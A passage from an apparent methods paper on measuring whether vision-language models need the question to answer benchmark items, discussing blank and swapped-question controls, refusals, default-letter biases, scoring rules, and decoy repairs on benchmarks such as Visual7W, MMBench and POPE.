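An evaluator using only one control could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose. The unrelated picture was the worst condition for GPT-4o and the best for Llama-4-Scout. Ovis2-8B fell from 48.4% with no picture to zero with a blank one, which looks more like a failure to give a usable answer than a loss of information.

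For questions, a reasonable set of blanks is silent deletion, a notice and one readable placeholder, with the same instruction to choose an option in every run, including the one with the true question. The highest of the three scores is the best evidence of what the model can do without the question, because a strange or discouraging prompt can hide that ability. Even this score is a lower bound, as Balepur and colleagues say of their models' options-only scores, which might rise with better prompts. Picking the highest of several scores also favours lucky runs, so it is safer to choose the blank on one set of items and report its score on another.

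The remaining reply is to use a swapped question instead of a blank.

### Refusals, captions and default answers

A model given no question may respond with a refusal, a request for the question, a description of the picture or an answer it gives often. Each affects the score differently, and the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) give a good example of removing the images in *LiteMedCoT-VL*. They tested small models with and without images on PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark with four options per item. Without images, two of the models, InternVL2-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, both fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing on 2,000 items would rarely produce a score that low, and two different models would be unlikely to get the same score by chance.

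Ma and colleagues explain that the models defaulted to the most frequent answer position. Their own count of the test answers points to a different position:

| Right answer | Items | Score of a model that always picks this letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 437 | 21.9% |
| B | 638 | 31.9% |
| C | 610 | 30.5% |
| D | 315 | 15.8% |

The correct answer is most often in position B, so always choosing B would have earned 31.9%. The observed score is what a model would get by always answering A. The instructions ended with the letter A as a sample output, which may have encouraged that choice. Counting the letters each model chose would show whether it always answered A.

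The same table changes how to read the other results. Ma and colleagues take scores above 25% without images as a sign that models exploit clues in the text. Two of those scores, 32.9% and 32.3%, are within about a point of what a model would score by always answering B. Only Qwen3-VL-4B's 36.5% is clearly higher. Even with the images, InternVL2-2B scored 31.7%, slightly less than always answering B would. When the right answers are unevenly spread across the options, the evaluator should therefore report the score of the best constant answer next to the chance level.

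Rotating the options, as Kołos and colleagues do, removes this problem, because a model that always answers A can't be right in every rotation. Always choosing the same letter therefore can't explain the 39.5–56.0% that their models scored on multiple-choice items without questions. Rotation does not control for a preference for certain content, such as the longest option or "none of the above".

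Their yes/no items had no such protection. Without the question, five configurations scored between 51.0% and 53.1%, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45.4% on 714 items, about two and a half standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. Refusals could produce such a score, and so could a bias towards "yes" or "no" if the correct answers are not evenly split between the two.

Captions can distort a score in either direction. If the bus item is open-ended and the model writes "A purple bus on a grey street", an exact-match rule marks it wrong, while a rule that searches for the word "purple" marks it right. The second rule credits the model with answering a question it never received.

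### Logging and scoring the outputs

The evaluator should save the model's complete raw output and the exact text it received, including the template and system message. Recording the limit on output length also helps. Kołos and colleagues allowed 64 tokens for most models that answer without extended reasoning, and a model that begins with a description could reach such a limit before it names an option.

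Next, each output needs to be labelled as a valid choice, a refusal, a request for the question, a description or something else. On a large benchmark, another language model can label the outputs, but someone should check a sample by hand. Kołos and colleagues used a model to sort wrong open-ended answers into types, including refusals, and Asadi and colleagues used one to flag answers that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The run with the true question needs the same labels, because some models refuse even when they are given the question. On the complete open-ended items of the Polish benchmark, the refusal rate ranged from zero to about 12% across models.

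Automatic answer extraction also needs care. Zhang and colleagues take the first valid option letter in the output and count the item as wrong if there is none. If implemented carelessly, this rule would record "A question is needed before I can choose" as answer A.

Ma and colleagues avoid extraction by comparing the scores the model assigns to the four letters as its next token and taking the highest. This makes every run repeatable, but it hides refusals, because a model that would have declined is still recorded as choosing the highest-scoring letter. Written reasoning can expose such cases. In one example from Balepur and colleagues, a model wrote that it could not make a definitive prediction and then picked D.

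To detect a default letter, the evaluator can compare how often the model chooses each letter with the blank and with the true question. Sridhar and colleagues use a standard measure of such shifts. If p is the share of answers that go to a letter with complete inputs and q the share with the blank, the shift is

the sum over all letters of q × ln(q / p).

The shift is zero when each letter's share of the answers is the same with and without the question. If a model spreads its answers evenly over four letters with the question, but without it answers A 70% of the time and each other letter 10%, the shift is 0.45. If it always answers A without the question, the shift is 1.39. When the right answers are evenly spread over the letters, nothing in the pictures can justify favoring A.

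One accuracy score isn't enough when a model refuses some items. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly with the question. With a blank prompt, it declines 400 items and gets 420 of the other 600 right. Its accuracy is 42% if refusals count as wrong, and 52% if each refusal gets the 25% credit expected from guessing. Accuracy on the answered items alone is 70%, but the model may have answered the easier ones, so this figure should be compared with its accuracy on the same 600 items when it had the question.

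If the true-question run also counts refusals as wrong, the evaluator should report the first figure as the main result, with the number of refusals next to it. If refusals are common, the evaluator can rerun both conditions with an instruction to choose an option even when unsure. A large rise in the blank score would mean that much of the original drop came from refusals.

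## Writing the irrelevant prompt

The text in an irrelevant prompt can be very different from the true question or differ from it by a single word. The table shows five choices for the bus item, starting with the least similar. It uses the harder options (purple, grey, green and white), which all match something in the photograph.

| Irrelevant prompt | Text in place of "What colour is the bus?" | What it shares with the true question | Right response |
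|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | xq7 ldv p#w o3t zk | length | none |
| Unrelated sentence | The library closes early on Fridays. | length, ordinary language | none |
| Swapped question | Which of these animals is a mammal? | the above, and the form of a question | decline |
| Absent object | What colour is the bicycle? | the above, and the type of answer | decline |
| Another object in the picture | What colour is the van? | the above, and an object the model can find | white |

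Random characters test whether it matters that some text fills the question's place. They are about as unfamiliar to the model as a blank, so the unfamiliar-input objection applies to them too. An unrelated sentence, such as a remark about library hours, is ordinary language, although users would rarely follow it with a list of four colours. If the model scores differently with the unrelated sentence than with the swapped question, it is reacting to being asked something.

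A swapped question is normal input, but one chosen at random usually changes the type of answer as well as the topic. If the new question asks for an animal and the four answer options are colours, a model could detect the mismatch without using the photograph. A fall in the score might then show only that the model had been using the words "What colour" in the original question.

The question about a bicycle keeps those words and changes only the object. A model that picks the colour of whatever stands out most in the picture will answer "purple" whether the question is about the bus or the bicycle, so its score will not fall. The absent-object question therefore tests whether the model uses the object's name as well as the type of answer required.

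The question about the van is not strictly irrelevant, because it is a fair question about the same photograph. It is also the strongest test of whether the model uses the question's content, because the model has to switch to one particular answer to be right. None of the options is right for the other four prompts, so a model that has to choose one may reasonably stay with "purple", and a switch to "green" could be a guess.

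Evaluators can score such questions in pairs, giving credit only when the model answers correctly for both the bus and the van. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer twice, so it never gets both right and scores 0%, however well it recognizes what is in the picture. Guessing independently among four options would score (1/4)² = 6.25% on average.

These questions take more work to write. The writer has to know what else is in the picture and include both answers among the options, which rules out the easy decoys (orange, turquoise and pink). Benchmarks that list each picture's objects and their attributes make this easier. Each edit also tests only the word it changes. Replacing "bus" with "van" shows whether the model uses the noun, and a question that depends on another word needs its own edit.

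### Irrelevant instructions in text-only tests

An experiment by Webson and Pavlick (2021) shows why it helps to compare several kinds of control prompt. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, they had language models decide whether the first sentence in a pair supports the second. They put each pair into more than 30 templates in five groups.

| Template | Text between the two sentences | Accuracy after a few labelled examples |
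|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | the standard of comparison |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | lower for some models |
| Extremely misleading | "is the sentiment positive?" | lower for some models |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock | about the same |
| Null | nothing | much lower for most models |

The models ranged from 235 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3), and were given between 4 and 256 labelled examples in the same template as the test items. They learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, but most did far worse with null templates.

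If Webson and Pavlick had used only null templates as a control, they could have concluded that the models benefit from being told what to do. The irrelevant templates ruled this out, because a sentence about soup stock helped just as much as an instruction. Someone who evaluates a vision-language model with only a blank prompt as a control can make the same mistake.

The labelled examples may explain the result, because a model that has seen 32 pairs marked "yes" or "no" may work out the task from them without an instruction. Webson and Pavlick therefore also ran the test without examples. Only the instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow written instructions) then did clearly better than chance. The strongest, T0++, was the only one whose accuracy was significantly higher with instructive templates than with every other group of templates.

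T0++ scored 78% when the template was a question about whether the text was grammatical, as high as with a proper instruction. If it had answered that question, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English, it scored 72%. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring that high.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the same kinds of template to online workers, each of whom saw a single test item before any control items. With the Middle English remark, people matched the intended answer 79% of the time. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, each matched it 83% of the time, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Both people and models seem to fall back on the obvious task when the instruction is useless, so good performance with an irrelevant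 instruction is poor evidence that a model can't follow instructions.

People and models responded differently to the misleading templates. Webson and colleagues chose the sentence pairs so that the misleading instruction and the original task always had opposite answers. When the template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0% on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the original task, which means they ignored the instruction, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Each model's score is based on only five items. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 came closest to people, though its results varied a lot between templates. The van question works the same way, since a model that ignores the new question gives a wrong answer.

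Irrelevant text can still raise the scores of recent instruction-tuned models, which an evaluator might not expect of a control. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that have nothing to do with the task but raise a model's score. For Qwen3.5-27B, the prompts they found averaged 73.2% over seven text benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that tunes the prompt to each benchmark and 60.1% for the best of seven standard reasoning prompts. The search tried dozens of candidates and kept the best, so the 73.2% does not represent a typical unrelated sentence.

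Batorski and colleagues also compared readable prompts with gibberish on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Qwen3.5-27B was about equally accurate with both (54.4% readable, 55.2% gibberish). But when they searched for prompts that make the model choose option A, readable prompts about coming first succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. A direct order to pick the first answer worked 92.2% of the time. A readable sentence can evidently hint at an answer, so the evaluator should use several unrelated sentences on different subjects and report how much the score varies among them.

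All three studies changed the instruction but kept the two sentences or the test question. For the bus item, this is closer to replacing "Answer with one letter" than to replacing "What colour is the bus?" The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much of its score on a visual benchmark a model would keep without the questions.

### Swapping an input and counting changed answers

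The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test does replace the content. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* introduced it for tasks whose input has two parts, such as a picture and a question. The evaluator first runs the model on complete items and keeps those where it gives a substantive answer, leaving out any where it already gives a default label such as "no answer". The next step replaces one part of each item with the same part of another item, chosen at random. Since the two parts no longer belong together, the default label should now be right, and a model that uses the replaced part should change its answer. With five random replacements per item, the score is

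attentiveness = changed answers / (5 × items kept).

The test needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals, but it relies on the old answer being wrong after the swap. The researchers checked this by hand on 50 swapped items from each dataset. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, the old answer was wrong for 46 of the 50 (92%). All four exceptions were among the 25 items with a swapped picture, not the 25 with a swapped question, and they were mainly yes/no questions whose answer was "no" for both pictures.

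The visual tests involved swapping each part of the input in turn for two models, BLIP and ViLT. In the second dataset, NLVR2, the task is to judge whether a statement about a pair of pictures is true.

| Dataset | Model | Answers changed after swapping the text | Answers changed after swapping the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | BLIP | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| VQA 2.0 | ViLT | 89.3% | 63.6% |
| NLVR2 | BLIP | 96.0% | 95.9% |
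| NLVR2 | ViLT | 93.1% | 93.3% |

On VQA 2.0, both models changed their answers more often when given a new question than when given a new picture. The paper concludes instead that the models are more attentive to images. This looks like a mistake, because the paper defines a higher score as more attention to the part that was swapped. The gap also somewhat overstates the difference in attention, because only 21 of the 25 picture swaps (84%) in the hand-checked sample called for a new answer, so even an ideal model might not score much above 84% on picture swaps.

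The roughly 10% of answers that stayed the same when the question was swapped are fairly strong evidence that the models sometimes ignored the question, but the 90% that changed are much weaker evidence of understanding. If "What colour is the bus?" is replaced by "How many people are there?", a model that reads only the first two words will still change its answer. The word-matching program from the sleeping-dog example would even get a perfect score, because it switches from "yes" to "no" whenever the new question names an object that is not in the picture. The paper similarly warns about models that rely on words shared by the two parts.

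Multiple-choice items need an extra baseline because they often have no option for "no answer". After a swap to the question about mammals, a model that guesses among the four colours will change its answer three times out of four. If the model samples its output at random, some answers may also change without a swap. Running the true question twice shows how often this happens.

Random swaps work badly when a benchmark's items are alike. The researchers dropped SNLI, the set of sentence pairs discussed earlier, because the assumption held for only 70% of the sampled pairs. Its sentences come from image captions and keep mentioning the same few kinds of people, so two sentences from different items can still contradict each other. A benchmark made up entirely of street scenes would have the same problem. A question about a van in one image could also fit another image, and scoring the model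 against the old answer would then be a mistake. The researchers therefore advise checking a sample of swaps by hand on every new benchmark.

### Irrelevant text is not neutral

A control prompt should remove information without favouring any answer. Irrelevant text often fails this requirement, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, using yes/no questions about pictures. They ran four vision-language models on each question alone, then again with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence after it. They excluded sentences that contained words such as "yes" or "no" or that a separate model rated as similar to the picture.

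For each run, they measured the margin between the two answers,

m = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is positive when the model leans towards "yes" and larger the surer it is. If m is the margin for the question alone and m′ the margin with the extra sentence, a straight line describes the change well:

m′ ≈ a m + b.

The slope a was below 1 in most of the tests, so the extra text made the models less sure of their answers. The intercept b moves every margin in the same direction. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark about which objects are in a picture, the fit gave a = 0.55 and b = −1.05.

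| Margin with the question alone | Calculation | Margin with the extra text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 | −0.225 | flips from "yes" to "no" |
| 3.0 | 0.55 × 3.0 − 1.05 | 0.60 | stays "yes" |
| −1.5 | 0.55 × (−1.5) − 1.05 | −1.875 | stays "no", more firmly |

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a margin of 1.5 means an 82% probability of "yes", which the extra text lowers to 44%. A margin of 3.0 means 95%, which falls to 65%. A "yes" changes to "no" when a m + b is below zero, which happens when the original margin is below −b/a = 1.05/0.55, or about 1.91. On this line, a "no" never changes to "yes", because a negative margin stays negative.

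These values come from runs in which the line "The following caption is possibly related to the image" came before the sentence. The paper's main text lists them under the neutral wording, but its appendix gives a = 0.71 and b = −1.24 for that wording. The fit also overstates how often the model's written answers changed. In the appendix, 16.5% of answers flip in this setting, apparently judging by the sign of the margin, but only 2.3% of written answers flip in the main results.

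Presenting the sentence as a possible caption made the effect much larger for some models and hardly changed it for others. The table gives the results on MME, a broader benchmark of yes/no questions.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, sentence added | Accuracy, sentence as possible caption | Flips, sentence added | Flips, sentence as possible caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
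| Qwen2-VL-2B | 79.9% | 69.3% | 59.1% | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 60.1% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.9% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

About 9% of LLaVA's answers changed when the sentence appeared without the caption line, but its accuracy moved by only 0.1 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the sentence's effect.

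Much of the shift came from the caption line. On POPE, that line alone flipped 13.5% of LLaVA's answers by the appendix's count, compared with 16.5% when the sentence followed it. Position mattered even more, since only 3.7% flipped when the caption line and the sentence came before the question.

The direction of the shift depended on the answer words, so irrelevant text does not always push models towards "no". When Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA to answer "True" or "False", the same kind of text pushed it towards "True". With the caption wording, the share of positive answers on POPE rose from 44% to 87%. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the extra text lowered accuracy by 0 to 5.3 points.

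Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in *Words or Vision*, which also added unrelated Wikipedia passages to questions about pictures. Accuracy on a sample from VQA 2.0 fell from 79.45% to 79.43% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 85.5% to 83.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The prompts warned the models that the text might contain errors, which may explain part of the difference. Passages that shared words with the question influenced the answers more, even though they had nothing to do with the picture. A swapped question that mentions something in the picture or the options could likewise distort a score more than one on an unrelated subject.

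Both studies added text to the true question, whereas a control prompt replaces it. The margin m comes from a run in which the model has the question, so a control run has no such margin to shrink or shift. An evaluator therefore can't use a and b from Wang and colleagues to correct a control score.

Even so, text unrelated to the picture can favour one answer, and how strongly it does so can depend on its wording, its position and the answer format. On AMBER, another of the yes/no benchmarks, "no" is right for 66% of the questions, so an irrelevant prompt that pushed a model towards "no" could make it seem that the benchmark can be answered almost without its questions.

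To check whether an irrelevant prompt itself pushes the model toward one answer, the evaluator can run it with unrelated pictures and see whether the same answer still dominates. It also helps to draw several replacement prompts for each item, fix them in advance and give every model the same ones. Otherwise, a difference between two models may come from the prompts they happened to receive.

### When declining is the right response

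If a question asks about a bicycle that is not in the picture, the correct response is to say that there is no bicycle. The evaluator can therefore score the same output both by comparing it with the answer to the original question (control scoring) and by checking whether the model declined to answer (abstention scoring).

| Response to "What colour is the bicycle?" | Control scoring | Abstention scoring |
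|---|---|---|
| "Purple" | right | wrong |
| "Green" | wrong | wrong |
| "There is no bicycle." | wrong | right |

Control scoring measures how much of the original score remains without the original question. It gives "green" and "There is no bicycle" the same score, although only the second shows that the model used the question it was given. Abstention scoring measures whether the model detects that the question does not fit the picture. It can't show whether the model found the original answer by a shortcut, because it scores "purple" and "green" the same.

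A model can therefore get a low control score even if it is very poor at abstaining. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) notes that vision-language models can give wrong answers to questions about objects that are not in the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test in which a swap made the object named in a yes/no question differ from the one in the picture. The right answer was always "no", but six models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time.

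How often a model abstains depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested models on questions that the photograph did not contain enough evidence to answer. When the models simply had to respond, eight open models declined 11.4% of these questions on average, and three closed ones declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked outright whether the question was answerable, the open models rejected 78.0% and the closed ones 94.9%. But with that prompt the open models also rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed ones 32%. The researchers could tell answerable from unanswerable questions by a small model's internal state even when it went on to answer, so a failure to decline does not prove that the mismatch had no effect inside the model.

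Abstention tests can have shortcuts too. *Dr. No* (2026) describes three kinds of unanswerable item in MM-UPD: the right option is missing, the options do not fit the question, or the question does not fit the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports that a small classifier given only the questions and options could tell MM-UPD's answerable items from its unanswerable ones 90% of the time. A similar classifier was right only 54% of the time on UNK-VQA, which was built by altering questions and pictures, for example by replacing a noun.

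For abstention scoring, a question about an absent object is much better than a randomly swapped question. A random swap can pair a question about mammals with four colours as the answer options, and a model can then decline because the options make no sense, without using the picture. If the question is "What colour is the bicycle?" and the picture has no bicycle, the options fit the question, so the model has to look at the picture to find out that the bicycle is missing.

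The two kinds of scoring also need different answer formats. For control scoring, the model should have to pick one of the original options in every run, because refusals exaggerate the question effect, as they do with a blank prompt. For abstention scoring, the model needs a way to decline, either in free text or through an option such as "cannot be answered". That option has to appear with the true questions as well, which lowers chance accuracy with four colours from 25% to 20%. Models may still not use it. In *Seeing without Looking*, six of seven models never chose an added "unknown" option even when they received no picture, and the seventh chose it for 11% of the items.

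## Running the control on question-answering benchmarks

How much of its score a model can keep without the question depends on the type of item. A multiple-choice item still shows the correct answer among its options. A yes/no item leaves two answers that fit almost any picture, and an open-ended item leaves no answers to choose from.

| Item type | What the model receives in the control run | Score from guessing | What to expect |
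|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | picture, options, format instruction | 1 in k for k options, in a single pass | anything from chance to nearly the full score |
| Yes/no | picture, instruction to answer yes or no | 50% | about chance |
| Open-ended | picture, format instruction | about 0% | about 0% |

Multiple-choice items therefore need the most work, and the following steps cover them.

1. Fix the items, the order of the options, the format instruction and the scoring rule, and keep them the same in every run.
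2. Run the complete items.
3. Remove the question but keep the picture and options, once with a blank prompt and once with a swapped question.
4. Remove the picture but keep the question and options.
5. Remove both, so that the model has only the options.
6. Save the result for every item as well as the totals, because repairs have to be made item by item.

Evaluators often skip the fifth step, in which the model sees only the options. Without it, they can't explain a high score in the third step, in which the model sees the picture and options but not the question. Suppose a model scores 60% in the third step with four options per question. If it scores 25%, or chance, from the options alone, it is getting the answers from the pictures, and the benchmark needs wrong options that also fit the pictures. If it scores 58% from the options alone, the pictures hardly matter, and the problem is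 how the right answers differ from the wrong ones.

Without the question, a model normally scores near 50% on yes/no items, because a street photograph, for example, gives no reason to prefer either answer. A score well above 50% usually means that one answer is more common in the benchmark, or that certain kinds of picture tend to be paired with one answer. Benchmark authors can rule out both causes by writing one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for every picture.

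On open-ended items, a model given a blank or irrelevant prompt will almost certainly score zero, so the score reveals little about the model. A question about another object in the picture, such as a van, is a more useful control. Evaluators can also run the same questions with and without answer options to see how much the options help. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) did this with 27 language models on 15 text benchmarks. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were especially good at exploiting the options.

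### Where the points on Visual7W came from

*Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) reports an early and unusually complete set of these runs. It builds on a 2016 finding by Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten that models could do well on visual questions without the picture or the question. Its main example is Visual7W, which has 139,868 questions about 47,300 photographs, with one right answer and three decoys per question.

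Chao and colleagues trained a small network separately for each combination of inputs, so their results are partial-input baselines. The network takes one candidate answer at a time, along with any other inputs in the combination, and estimates how likely the candidate is to be right. The candidate with the highest estimate is its answer. The researchers also gave 1,000 of the items to online workers.

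| Information available | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Options alone | 52.9% | not tested |
| Picture and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 88.4% |

The question added only 3.3 points to the network's score but 13.1 points to people's. Chao and colleagues concluded that the network could not make full use of the questions, and that many items can be solved by recognising what is in the picture.

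The human results support the second conclusion better than the network's do. People had no obvious way to choose from the options alone, yet they got three quarters of the items right once they saw the picture. The network scored 62.4% with the picture, which is 37.4 points above guessing, but 27.9 of those points came from the options alone and the picture added only 9.5.

The network did well from the options because some answers were right more often than others. The training set had 19,503 different right answers, and each was the right answer to 3.6 questions on average. With three decoys per question, each would also appear as a decoy about 10.7 times if the decoys came evenly from the same list. The actual average was 7.2, because the decoy writers often used phrases that were never right answers.

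Chao and colleagues showed that simple counting is enough to exploit this. If an answer appears t times as the right answer and d times as a decoy in the training set, its estimated chance of being right is

t / (t + d/3).

An answer that was right 6 times and a decoy 6 times in training gets a value of 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. One that was right once and a decoy 9 times gets 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and one that never occurred gets 0.5. Choosing the option with the highest value, without using the picture, the question or a neural network, scored 48.7% on the test set.

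The picture shortcut has a different cause. The people who wrote the decoys saw the question and the right answer but not the photograph. For the question "What animal is running?", with "dog" as the right answer, they might write "tiger", "lion" and "cat". All three suit the question, but a photograph of a dog in a park rules them out. The photograph of the purple bus rules out the orange, turquoise and pink decoys in the same way.

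### Repairing the decoys

Chao and colleagues wrote two automatic procedures for choosing decoys, one intended to make each item unsolvable from the picture alone and the other from the question alone. Both take decoys from the right answers to other questions, which also evens out how often each answer is right.

Same-picture decoys are right answers to other questions about the same photograph. For the bus item, these might be "a white van", "in the street" and "during the day". All of them are true of the picture, so a model can't eliminate any from the picture alone.

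Similar-question decoys are correct answers to similar questions about other photographs. For example, "red" might come from "What colour is the train?" These decoys fit the question being asked, so a model can't rule them out from the question alone.

The table shows the network's scores on Visual7W after each repair. The last column uses three decoys of each kind, for seven options in total.

| Information available | Original decoys | Same-picture decoys | Similar-question decoys | Both kinds |
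|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| Options alone | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| Picture and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |

Same-picture decoys removed almost all of the picture shortcut but created a question shortcut. The network scored 84.1% with or without the picture, because it could answer a question that starts with "What colour" by choosing the only colour on the list. Similar-question decoys had the opposite weakness, since the network still scored 55.0% when given the picture and options without the question.

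With both kinds of decoys together, the question added 28.4 points, up from 3.3 with the original decoys. People scored 84.1% on the repaired items, 4.3 points lower than before, which Chao and colleagues attribute to the larger number of options. The repair is incomplete, because a model given only the question and options still scored 37.8%, well above the 14.3% from guessing.

A single decoy that suits both the picture and the question would be better, but such decoys are hard to find. Chao and colleagues give the example "What vehicle is pictured?", which any vehicle in the picture would answer correctly. The bus item is easier to repair because it asks about one of several coloured things. Benchmark authors can make their work easier by writing more questions like it.

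Evening out the answer frequencies doesn't stop a model from scoring well above chance without the question. In another test, Chao and colleagues kept the original decoys and added six more, drawn at random from the correct answers to other questions in proportion to how common they were. A model given only the options then scored 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten, but one given the picture and options still scored 40.3%. That score fell to 22.2% when the six added were same-picture and similar-question decoys instead.

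The automatic procedures have limits:

- They need several questions about each picture. When too few were available, Chao and colleagues filled the gaps with original decoys or common answers. This may be why the repair worked poorly on COCOQA, another dataset, where the picture and options still gave 60.7% and everything gave 75.9%.
- They can't improve yes/no questions, because the only sensible decoy for "yes" is "no".
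- They can let a second right answer through. The researchers rejected decoys whose meaning was too close to the right answer, with a cutoff of 0.9 on a standard similarity scale. "Lady" and "woman" score only 0.632 on that scale, lower than "cat" and "dog" at 0.857.

Many authors now have a language model write the decoys, which brings a different problem. *TemporalBench* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2024) started from detailed descriptions of short videos and had language models change small details, such as three slices of ginger to two. If each decoy changes a different detail, the right answer has more in common with the other options than any decoy does, so a language model can find it without watching the video. Neither option stands out in this way when there are only two, so *TemporalBench* pairs the right answer with one decoy at a time and gives credit only if the model chooses correctly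 in every pair.

The right answer can also stand out by being unlike the other options. Balepur and colleagues describe a school science item that asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model no longer picked the right answer. Running the model on the options alone can detect both faults.

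### Twenty-three benchmarks with swapped questions

Madaan and colleagues looked for the same shortcuts in 23 benchmarks. They tested models on the complete items, then again after swapping the question, the picture or both with those of other items. Their main results come from a majority vote among three sizes of Cambrian-1, an open vision-language model.

Only four benchmarks needed both the picture and the question: MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about photographs from COCO, a large image collection. POPE and MME have both "yes" and "no" as correct answers to questions about the same pictures, so a model that ignores either input does no better than guessing. The models could still answer some of the COCO questions about where objects are relative to each other without the right picture. They scored 54% on these with the wrong picture, compared with 32% when both inputs were wrong.

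The largest picture shortcut was in MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities. With swapped questions, the models scored 41 points higher than when both the picture and the question were wrong. Madaan and colleagues also found picture shortcuts in TextVQA, ChartQA, SEED-Bench, MMMU-Pro, MMVP, Q-Bench and MMStar. They blame these shortcuts on benchmark designers' narrow focus on stopping text shortcuts.

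On Q-Bench, a test of low-level vision, the results varied with the type of question. With swapped questions, the models scored 55% on "what" items, compared with 31% when both the image and the question were wrong. On yes/no items, they scored 51% and 53%, respectively.

Interpreting these results requires knowing whether the original answer options were kept when the question was swapped. The description of the method states only that the text comes from another item, but an illustration in the paper shows a picture of two creatures with a swapped question about the location of a giraffe and the original options (competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory). The MMBench result also suggests that the options were kept. If they had been replaced along with the question, the right answer would usually have been missing, and the picture could hardly have raised the score by 41 points.

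A swapped question is normal by itself, but a question about a giraffe with four ecological relationships as the answer options is not a normal multiple-choice prompt. This slightly weakens Madaan and colleagues' argument that a swapped question, unlike a blank one, gives the model normal input.

### Larger and newer models

Madaan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and generations. The table shows their results on the Chinese version of MMBench. LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1 date from 2024, and the two Qwen models from 2025.

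| Model | Everything | Question swapped | Question effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 73% | 66% | 7 points |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| Cambrian-1 13B | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| Cambrian-1 34B | 85% | 73% | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88% | 75% | 13 points |

Madaan and colleagues ask whether rising scores reflect real progress or just better use of shortcuts. On MMBench, both seem to contribute. Qwen3-VL scored 12 points higher than Cambrian-1 8B on the complete items and 7 points higher with swapped questions. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require the right question, but the drop in score from swapping questions also grew by 5 points.

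On POPE, all the models scored about 50% with swapped questions, whatever their size or age. This suggests that the benchmark has no shortcut that would let better models guess the answer from the picture alone.

Madaan and colleagues also tried adding a "None" option, so that a model could reject a question that did not fit. They call the experiment preliminary and show a few examples from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no overall rates. In one example, the question asks for the air temperature on a cold, rainy day, and the options are salty, sour, sweet and none. Both models chose "sour" to match the picture. One response described the question as a distraction, and the other noted that it mixed taste with temperature.

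These models evidently processed the question and detected that it didn't fit. They still chose the option that matched the picture, perhaps because they treated the mismatch as a user error. A "None" option therefore doesn't reliably stop a model from matching the options to the picture. The written answers also show that a model can process the new question after a swap and still give its original answer.

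In another example, the swapped question asks which country is highlighted, and the options are seeds, leaves, fruit and none. One model correctly chose "None" because no option was a country, while the other chose "leaves" because the picture showed mint. Such examples can't show how often models reject a swapped question, so an evaluator who adds a "None" option should report how often each model chooses it, for both the swapped questions and the original ones.

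### A benchmark that used the control during construction

Kołos and colleagues used the control while building their Polish benchmark, PoVisLE, but models can still often answer the final test set's multiple-choice items from the picture without the question. The set contains 643 multiple-choice, 714 yes/no and 603 open-ended items. The table gives the scores for the first two types. Without the question, every model scored zero on the open-ended items.

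| Model | Multiple choice, everything | Multiple choice, no question | Multiple choice, no picture | Yes/no, everything | Yes/no, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% | 83.9% | 51.5% |
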